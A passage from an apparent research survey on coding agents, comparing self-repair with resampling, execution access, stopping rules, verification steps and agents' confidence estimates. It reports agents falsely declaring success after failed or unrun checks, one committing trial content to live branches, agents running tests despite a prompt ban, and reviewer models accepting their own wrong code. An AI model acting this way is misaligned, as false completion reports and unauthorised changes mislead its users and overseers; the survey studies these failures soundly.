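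The advice didn't need to match the failure, however. Instructions written for a different type of failure on the same task did just as well (86.1%), and so did one fixed set of instructions per task. The benefit apparently came from general knowledge of the task, which the model could have had from the start. Its first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9% when the initial prompt included the fixed instructions, though that prompt was also worded differently. This resembles the word-list experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which the review prompt stated a requirement that the first prompt left out.

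When Aphale and Singh showed the model its failed program and asked for an edit, it recovered from only 21.4% of the failures. This is consistent with the model anchoring on the failed program, although the wording of the request also changed. The standard instruction to grasp objects at the centre was wrong for a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, and it lowered recovery on that task from 97.5% to 82.5%.

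### Tests as advice and tests as a stopping rule

In all of these studies, an outside check decides which attempt counts as a success, so they don't show that small models can do without test results. Verma's 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 56.6% to 74.9% by blind resampling because the scoring tests picked out the first correct program among as many as nine. Without those tests, there would have been no way to tell which program to submit. The resampling results cast doubt on the value of feedback as advice about what to change, but they also show that a reliable verdict can add about 18 points even if the model never sees the reason for it.

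None of these studies examines blind resampling that stops when a program passes the model's own tests. A false rejection would only lead to another attempt if test errors were independent across attempts, but a faulty test suite repeats the same error every time. If one expected output is wrong, no correct program can pass, and the loop can end only with a wrong program that shares the error. This would happen often, since 43% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suites contain a mistake. An agent that retries against its own tests therefore needs a way to drop or correct a test, for instance when several independent attempts all fail it with the same output.

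Self-Debug includes one comparison in which no outside test chose the answer. On database queries, repairing a single query with Codex was as accurate as sampling 16 queries and choosing the one with the most common result. Repair therefore reduced the sampling needed, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gained at most about one percentage point from it on the same queries, so the benefit may depend more on Codex than on the method.

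### Larger models

If anchoring harms more capable models less, repair should catch up with resampling as models get larger. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found this pattern on HumanEval, with five attempts in each condition.

| Solved on HumanEval | Repair with error messages | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
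| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Repair also used fewer tokens, about half as many for the 70-billion-parameter model. The differences in accuracy are small, though, since 2.4 points on HumanEval is only four problems. The two conditions also differed in temperature as well as feedback. Arimbur ran repair at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and the independent attempts at 0.8, where it varies its choices. A fair test would use the same temperature for both, as Verma did.

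The kind of error affected how often repair worked. Across Arimbur's seven models, repair fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error shows where the fault is, whereas after a wrong answer the model has to find it. GPT-4 also had difficulty with this in the study by Olausson and colleagues. Asking the model to reason about the cause of an error before fixing it helped Llama 3.3 70B more than the 8B model. With that prompt, the 70B model gained 12.2 points over two rounds instead of 6.7, though its first-attempt score also varied by up to three points between runs.

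The strongest models Arimbur tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, improved by 9.8 and 17.1 points with repair, but Arimbur left them out of the comparison with resampling to save money. It is therefore unclear whether the feedback helped or only the extra attempts did. Some repairs may also have had little to do with programming logic. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 LiveCodeBench problems at first and eight after repair, and Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format.

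None of these controlled comparisons includes a current frontier model. The closest evidence is GPT-4's mixed result from 2023, the near-ties at 32 to 70 billion parameters, and a robot-stacking test in which a 32-billion-parameter model solved the same 52 of 55 failures with and without guidance. These results suggest that seeing a failed program does a strong model little harm on short tasks. They can't be used to estimate how much the feedback helps, because models that solve over 90% of a benchmark leave too few failures to measure it. Short problems also favor blind resampling, because a fresh attempt requires only a few lines of code, whereas an agent that starts over after a hundred steps on a repository discards far more work.

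## Coding agents with and without the ability to run code

In a repository, a coding agent has to find the faulty code, choose which tests to run and decide when to stop. Agents that fix bugs in well-known Python projects do only slightly worse when they can't run code, even though running it could help with all three tasks. The tests they choose seldom expose their wrong fixes. On less familiar tasks, agents depend far more on seeing the results of running code. An extra check before the agent finishes tends to raise scores by a few points, and a check by a separate model works best.

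### Forbidding execution

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks, across four scaffolds and twelve models. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, but this ranged from twice for GPT-5.2 in one scaffold to almost 19 times for Claude 4 Sonnet in another. Tests passed more often late in a run than early, and the researchers take this as a sign that the agents' understanding improved. But agents often begin by reproducing the bug, which should make a test fail, so early failures don't necessarily show poor understanding.

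Records like these can't show whether testing helped, because agents may test more when a task is hard. Lin and colleagues therefore ran three agents on the same 200 tasks under five settings, for 3,000 attempts in all. The tasks were the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with the much weaker open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

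In the strictest setting, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers left the project's dependencies uninstalled. The agent could still search, read and edit files. Two other settings limited the agent to one or three test runs. Another allowed any number but asked the agent to keep the cost in mind.

| Tasks resolved | Forbidden | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
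|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

Claude Code resolved 64% of the Lite tasks when it could execute code and 63% when it could not, but without execution it used 56% fewer tokens and 48% less time. On Verified, forbidding execution lowered its resolution rate by three points and its token use by 62%. Codex's token savings were much smaller, at 13.5% on Lite and under 1% on Verified. Across both commercial agents, forbidding execution lowered the resolution rate by an average of 1.25 points.

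The rationed settings are hard to interpret because the agents were asked to keep to the budgets but not forced to. With a budget of one, Claude Code launched more than six test runs per task, while Codex launched about 1.2. OpenCode did best with a budget of one, mainly because it produced a patch more often. Lin and colleagues suggest that with unlimited execution, test output filled OpenCode's limited context. But OpenCode launched more test runs with a budget of one than with no limit (12.9 against 10.7 per task on Lite), so the wording of the prompt may explain its result better than the amount of testing does.

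### How an agent's tests can pass on a wrong fix

Claude Code and Codex nearly always ran something after their first edit, even on tasks they failed. At least one of those runs succeeded in 81% of such failed cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. This helps explain why the agents did almost as well without execution. A passing test gives an agent no reason to change its patch, even if the patch is wrong. Execution improves the result only if a wrong patch fails a test and the agent then repairs it.

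The agents' test results differed little between right and wrong patches. On tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without execution, 49% of its test runs after the first edit succeeded, compared with 41% on tasks it failed. For Codex the figures were 52% and 56%, so by this rough measure its test runs would not help filter out wrong patches.

The 81% and 100% overstate how often agents had properly validated a wrong fix. Any successful run after the first edit counted, even if the agent later changed the patch, and a script could count as successful just by finishing without an error. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Claude Code failed 58 tasks in both settings, but the 81% comes from a group of 84, which is the number of tasks it failed in at least one setting. That group would include 15 tasks that it solved when it could run code. Even if all 15 had a successful run, the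 share among the remaining tasks would still be 77%.

The commercial agents also didn't need execution to find the bug. On tasks they solved both with and without it, they edited the right file more than 95% of the time in each setting. Claude Code ran code before its first edit on 55% of these tasks, but about half of those runs gave no useful clue, often because the environment was broken. Even with unrestricted execution, 54% of Claude Code's attempts and 60.5% of Codex's consisted of a single edit, so feedback on that edit led to no further changes.

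OpenCode, by contrast, saw validation succeed only 11% of the time on the failed tasks where it ran any. Validation rarely gave it a false sign of success, but it couldn't use the failures to produce a working fix.

### How far the result extends

Contamination is a concern with these tasks. Lin and colleagues argue that their agents weren't reproducing memorised fixes, since Claude Code produced the same patch with and without the ability to run code only 24% of the time, and Codex only 1%. But a model can memorise which function to change without memorising the exact text. The researchers also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared, but this is weak protection because Verified is a selection from a 2023 benchmark whose fixes were already public. OpenCode also resolved only about 10% of tasks, so its score had little room to fall.

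Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and roughly half of those attempts returned a clear pass or fail. Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified half with test commands blocked by the software, and Claude Code resolved 63% of tasks instead of 67%. These test runs therefore don't seem to explain why the ban made so little difference.

Sample size is a more serious limit. On Verified, Claude Code solved nine tasks only when it could run code and six only when it could not. Those counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 11 from running code. A formal test showed equivalence within five points in only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified. Lin and colleagues also say they refuted the idea that running code helps more on complex bugs, because Claude Code did better without it on fixes with at least four separate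 changes. But there were only 13 such tasks, of which Claude Code solved six without running code and three with it.

The resolve rate may also understate the value of checking. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a Django task about a wrapper around an output stream. Calling the wrapper's `flush` method was supposed to make the stream show its text immediately, but it had no effect. Qwen3-Coder-30B made the wrapper flush after every write and left the `flush` method itself broken. The official test passed because it checked only that a flush had happened at some point. The patch also introduced a crash on output objects that had no `flush` method. An agent that tested `flush` separately from writing could have caught the mistake, but its benchmark score would not have changed.

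### Agents that write test files and agents that don't

An agent that can run code still has to decide whether to write new tests. Chen and colleagues studied agent-written tests by comparing six models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models used mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases.

| Model | Tasks with new test files | Tasks resolved |
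|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 did well while almost never writing a test file, but test files may still help the other models, which differ from it in much besides their testing habits. GPT-5.2 may also have checked its work with existing tests or short commands, which the count leaves out. Agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.5 times, versus 4.8 on tasks they solved), probably because hard tasks lead to both failure and more testing, so this comparison doesn't show whether writing tests helps.

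Many of these files served more to observe the code's behavior than to test it. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per task that print a value and five that check one. A print statement doesn't check the value, so the agent has to judge whether it is right. More than half of the checks in these files required one exact value.

Chen and colleagues reran four of the models with different instructions to see the effect of changing whether they wrote test files. They asked the two models that had written test files least often to write them, and told two that had often written them not to.

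| Model | New instruction | Change in tasks resolved, of 500 | 95% interval, in points | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | −5 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | −13 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | −9 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed at 359, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, which gives an idea of how much single runs vary. Gemini began writing test files on only 37% of tasks, so its comparison is weak evidence.

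Kimi and DeepSeek both solved fewer tasks, and the intervals include losses of up to about six percentage points, or about 30 tasks, so the loss may be real. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it solved 21 fewer. Those tasks were selected by how the model behaved in both runs, so the figure is only suggestive. Both models could still run the repository's own tests. The experiment therefore measures the value of *new* test files when agents can check their work in other ways, which is a narrower question than whether agents benefit from testing. Some of the original runs also used an older version of the scaffold.

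### Carrying on after the tests pass

Many agents keep working after a test has passed. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They replayed the recorded commands and scored intermediate patches with the hidden tests. Because a stopping rule doesn't change the steps before the stop, they could work out which patch an agent would have submitted under each rule without running the model again.

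The study's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran the repository's tests on its changed code and got a pass in 60% of its mini-SWE-agent runs. It then issued about 18 more commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of those runs it submitted the same patch that had passed. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate scaffold with a review step before submission, it got a pass in 90% of runs, and 66% of their cost came afterwards. It kept the same patch only a little more than half the time.

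The researchers tested two stopping rules: submitting the patch the first time it passes, and waiting until the same patch has passed twice.

| Agent | Stop at first pass: cost, resolve rate | Stop after two passes: cost, resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | −24% to −31%, up to 3.9 points lower | −23%, −1.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | −60%, −5.4 points | −54%, −2.8 points |
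| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | −19%, +1.7 points | −14%, +0.9 points |

The −1.0 point figure comes from a replication on 386 new runs. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the rule safe only if they could exclude a loss of more than two points, and they couldn't. The saving is well established, but it is still uncertain whether the rule lowers quality.

The loss in resolve rate from the two-pass rule is the product of three quantities: the share of runs it stops, the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and the share of those changes that repair the patch minus the share that break it. In SWE-agent, these were 88%, 40% and 8%, which gives a loss of 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the third quantity was similar, but the agent would have changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs, so the resolve rate fell less.

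Later changes can improve an agent's patches. In the SWE-agent runs, 24 wrong patches became right between the first pass and the end, while 3 right ones became wrong. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better when it stopped early, because its later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

In about 30% of the runs that the rules stopped, the patch failed the hidden tests. Even when Qwen3.6 had run the repository's copy of the file or module that contains the hidden tests, 28% of its patches failed them. That copy doesn't yet include the new tests. In mini-SWE-agent, few of the incorrect patches that passed would have been repaired later.

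Asking the agent to stop worked less well than imposing a rule. At the first pass, the researchers asked Qwen3.6 whether to submit. It chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although 61–72% of the patches it chose to keep working on were already correct. A prompt telling it to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8% of the cost. Training the model on its own shortened runs saved 30%, with an estimated loss of 1.2 points.

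All eight models are open, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so frontier agents may behave differently. Four of the models rarely or never triggered the two-pass rule, because the repository's tests seldom passed during their runs.

### Requiring a check before the agent finishes

Developers have reported the opposite problem, agents that stop too soon. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, improved its own coding agent. The most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread it, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain told the agent to plan, build, verify and fix, and added a step that reminds it, when it tries to finish, to check its work against the task. Using the same model (GPT-5.2-Codex), the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0,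 a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%.

LangChain also gave the agent a map of its directories, warned it when time was running out, and alerted it when it kept editing the same file. It varied how much the model reasoned, too. At the highest reasoning setting throughout, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9%, while the next setting down scored 63.6%. Since this setting could shift the score by almost ten points, the required check may account for only a small part of the gain. The developers had also diagnosed failures on the same benchmark they used for scoring.

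*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) is a controlled test of 17 forms of checking, each added on its own. Seven models attempted 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, three times each. Without the added checks, they solved on average 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the gains in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the original.

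| Added step | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Cost, Terminal-Bench / SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08 / 0.94 |
| Request to recheck, made early enough for repairs | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13 / 1.20 |
| Refusal to let the agent finish (three versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 / 1.48–1.56 |
| Review by a separate model (four versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 / 1.00–1.04 |

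In the design closest to a plain required check, the agent was asked to run checks on its work when it tried to finish. This raised the score by 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it by 0.5 on SWE-bench. When the same request came as a system message, the scores rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. Differences this large between nearly identical designs suggest that chance strongly affects the results.

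Extra checking sometimes found real faults. On one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern that missed dates placed before an IP address, and it found the error after the software had blocked it from finishing. But checking can also damage the work. Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a deployment by committing trial content to the live branches, left the content there and failed the task.

Independent review has the best support, since all four versions of it raised the average on both benchmarks. The reviewer was Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model that started with a fresh context and could run its own checks but not edit the work. In a task to translate a COBOL program into Python, Qwen3.7-Max's version passed all the checks that the agent had chosen. The reviewer tried a subtraction that went below zero and found that the result had a minus sign, which the original format leaves out. A separate reviewer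 addresses the weakness in the Lin experiment, where the same agent chose both the fix and the tests.

The value of a required check depends on what it establishes. *CLI-Universe* (2026) describes another agent's attempt at the same COBOL task. The agent's comparison script crashed because of an undefined variable. The agent noted the error and declared success without rerunning the script, although all five versions of its program had written data to the wrong place. In one of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke the code that starts the tests, so neither of the two requested tests could run, but the agent still claimed a fix. A rule that required only an attempted check would accept both claims.

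Checking that a test reaches its target can prevent some of these errors. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) concerns agents that write fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed automatically generated inputs to software to make it fail. The system produced useful harnesses in 96 of 100 cases with all its checks, and in 84 without the check called adversarial probing. The 12 lost harnesses all compiled and ran but never reached the code they were meant to test.

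### Tasks where agents need to see results

Losing access to execution output appears to hurt agents more on newer tasks than on familiar Python bugs. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write static-analysis checkers, programs that search source code for a particular kind of bug without running it. In one variant, the agent could issue commands to build and run its checker but received only a neutral acknowledgement instead of the output. This variant and two other reduced versions of the system scored 26 to 39 points below the full system on 300 tasks. Part of that drop may not reflect worse checkers, because the score also depends on whether the agent followed a required process, but the drop is far larger than any that Lin and colleagues measured.

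The likely reason is that the agent can't work out the missing information by reading code. A strong model can often predict what a small change to Django will do, but not which lines a new checker will flag across a large body of code. It is also less likely to have seen the answer in training.

The content of feedback also matters in robot control. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), agents wrote programs for a simulated flying robot that handles objects. They succeeded 31.7% of the time when they saw only terminal output and 48.3% when they also saw a trace of the program's execution. When they could write a second program to view the scene from another angle or test an object by touching it, they succeeded 75% of the time. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), false declarations of completion fell from 25 of 60 trials to 5. A program can finish without an error while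 the object is still in the wrong place, so the agent needs a way to check the object's position before it reports success.

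## Agents' own estimates of whether they succeeded

An agent can estimate how likely its finished work is to be correct. If these estimates were reliable, the software running the agent could submit work with high estimates and send the rest to a person. In most experiments on code, however, models rate their failures almost as highly as their successes. Letting the reviewing model run code hasn't solved this problem, even for models from late 2026.

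### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates are calibrated if they match its actual success rates, so that about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70% succeed. The usual measure, calibration error, is the average gap between the mean estimate and the actual success rate across groups of similar estimates, weighted by group size. A simpler measure, overconfidence, is the average estimate minus the overall success rate.

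Discrimination is the ability to rate successes above failures. Researchers measure it with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at three:

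| Estimates | Successes | Failures | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 53 points | 0.59 | 1 |
| All lowered by 50 points | 40% | 30% | 3 points | 0.39 | 1 |
| Same for every task | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 |

Lowering every estimate improves calibration but not discrimination. The estimates in the last row are perfectly calibrated but don't discriminate, so no threshold would help choose which work to submit. The original estimates are far too high, yet a rule of submitting only work rated above 85% would always be right. Finding that threshold requires some past results.

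When a verifier only accepts or rejects, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so the two can be compared directly.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the run, and after reading the finished change. These agents could search and read the repository but not run code or tests, so the results cover only judgments made by reading.

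Each cell gives the average estimate, then the AUROC:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| Three-quarters through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After reading the change | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After looking for bugs in it | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

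After reading the finished change, all three models were overconfident by at least 34 points and no better at telling successes from failures than before any code was written. There were so few successes that the 95% intervals for AUROC are wide. For GPT, the interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Average AUROC fell for all three models, but the data can't show that reading the change makes estimates worse. The intervals after the work are low enough, however, to make it unlikely that GPT or Claude could separate good changes from bad ones well by reading them.

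Across the three models, the ordinary reviewers estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 72% of the wrong changes. A rule that submitted every change rated 70% or higher would therefore have submitted most of the wrong ones.

Estimates made during a run can be well calibrated without distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. GPT's and Claude's confidence fell as the work went on, and at some point in the run each model's calibration error was 0.19, lower than for any of its reviews of finished changes. This was because average confidence had moved closer to the true success rate. But confidence fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs, so stopping a run when confidence dropped would have ended both kinds. Gemini's estimates did get better at separating the two, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run.

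Discrimination can also improve while calibration gets worse. Taking the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work raised AUROC to 0.68, the best result for that model, but increased its overconfidence to 44 points.

### Plausible changes and the search for bugs

One task was to add a dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work began, one agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact setting that Chromium, the underlying browser engine, expects. The agent that read the finished change found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts from what makes the task hard. Here, reading the change couldn't confirm that Chromium would recognise the setting.

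Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving an estimate. One failed change to the Open Library project was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results. The change added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that the function that builds the output would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

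This prompt lowered calibration error for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell almost equally on correct changes (11 points) and wrong ones (12 points), and rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit known outcomes worked much better, with an error of 0.01. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on wrong changes (by 18 and 16 points) than on correct ones (by 5 and 8), possibly because they found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-hunting reviews cost about twice as much, at $0.52 each.

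The models' overconfidence doesn't come from a preference for their own work. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's changes higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

### Estimates by the agent doing the work

A fresh reader may lack information that the working agent has. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) therefore asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks and gave an estimate after every tool call and again after submitting.

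All ten models were overconfident. Only four (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off) distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submission than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they failed. Their estimates therefore separated the two groups better early in the run, then less well as confidence on the failed tasks caught up.

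The Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The different models and harder tasks may explain this difference, but so may the prompt. Kaddour and colleagues asked the model to evaluate the run so far, including any signs of confusion.

Barkan and colleagues also tested how models' estimates affect their decisions. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many jobs it accepted after seeing its failures, and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half and earned more, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. It already had some of that ability, but had been too confident to use it.

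### Reviewers that can run code

The obvious remedy is to let the reviewer test the change. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tried this with ten models, most of them released in the second half of 2026. The models first worked through chains of 20 requests in 140 Python projects. The study then took 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations separately, without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run tests.

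| Reviewer | Wrong ones accepted | Correct ones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

Across all ten models, 53% of the verdicts were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The GPT models rejected more wrong code only because they rejected more code, correct or not. Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but its rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58, the same as GPT-5.2-Codex's score from reading alone.

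In 94–98% of reviews, the reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the implementation, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two points. So the problem was what they chose to test or how they interpreted the results.

The models were more likely to accept wrong code if they had written it themselves. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. The GPT reviewers also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so they seem to have been more accepting of their own code whether or not it was correct.

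The sample was hard. Each wrong implementation came from an agent that had already judged it finished, so the easiest mistakes were probably gone. Language models wrote the task descriptions from the hidden tests, and some tests may require details that a description doesn't specify. Three models checked the descriptions for such gaps, but people have not yet reviewed them.

Running code looks more useful in a smaller experiment. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes to Django to review, which agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong. The models could run code, and the researchers varied how much effort the models made.

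| Wrong changes accepted | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at each effort level, so at high effort it roughly doubled the odds that an accepted change was correct. If a sixth of incoming changes were wrong, filtering with Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct changes from 83% to 91%.

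The actual rates of false acceptance may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the issue may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks. Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes in training. It accepted 71% of wrong changes when it relied on that memory and 46% when it did not, though differences in task difficulty might explain the gap.

Opus 5.5 did much better on the Django changes than on the code Cuadron and Gupta collected. The Django changes came from public benchmark submissions, many probably by weaker agents, and models catch weaker generators' errors more easily.

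Better evidence can make reviewers far more accurate. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that structured but unchecked evidence made reviewers catch more defects but also reject more good changes. With an evidence format chosen beforehand for each reviewer, five of six caught more defects and rejected fewer good changes, and two classified all 122 new cases correctly. The researchers conclude that the main remaining difficulty is producing equally reliable checks without the official tests.

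### What a single "wrong" is worth

Models can repair many mistakes that they fail to notice. In the chains of requests, an undetected mistake stayed in the code for the next request, and that request failed about twice as often. Without any feedback, models repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests while working on the next request. After a single message saying only that verification had failed, they repaired 28–60%.

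Occasional false alarms did little harm in these runs. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct submissions by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work passing, so the chance of breaking a right answer in the revision formula was about 2%. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points over a whole chain, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of the feedback. An agent this strong can therefore tolerate some unnecessary checks, as long as its doubts are right more often than chance.

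### Signals other than stated confidence

Some methods predict failure better than the agent's stated confidence does. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), the stated confidence of a large Qwen coding agent had an AUROC of 0.57, while a small model trained to imitate the agent reached 0.77 using only the agent's output. Even so, using the small model's signal to reject the agent's work lowered the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 49% to 44%.

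Another approach bases the estimate on a store of earlier experience. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.86 for this method on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the method scored 0.78–0.85. Like the predictors that Campos and colleagues tested, it may work largely by recognising the kinds of task that the agent tends to fail, which would still help decide what needs a human reviewer.

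Training can also improve estimates without giving the agent much insight. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training on outcomes raised the AUROC of estimates at individual steps from 0.52 to 0.72 on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. But a formula using only the step number and the amount of text written predicted the same trained agent's success with an AUROC of 0.79. For whole tasks, the improvement from training could have been due to chance.

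### Web, desktop and mobile tasks

On web and desktop tasks, models judge runs more accurately, perhaps because screenshots show the effects of an agent's actions. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge about 1,300 runs that scripts with access to the final state had labelled as successes or failures. The judges accepted 80–96% of the successes, but also 22–66% of the failures. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed work "agreement bias".

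In one kind of mistake, the judge approved an agent that was supposed to buy the cheapest product of some type. The agent had put the first search result in the cart without comparing prices or completing the purchase. Judges often wrote reasoning that justified such errors. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, a majority vote over several verdicts lowered the false acceptance rate only from 53% to 52%.

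The proposed remedy is to show the judge only the task and the first screenshot at first. The judge describes what a good run should involve before it sees what the agent did.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Successes accepted, two steps | Failures accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 22% | 85% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% | 87% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 88% | 24% |
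| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 60% | 92% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 66% | 90% | 49% |

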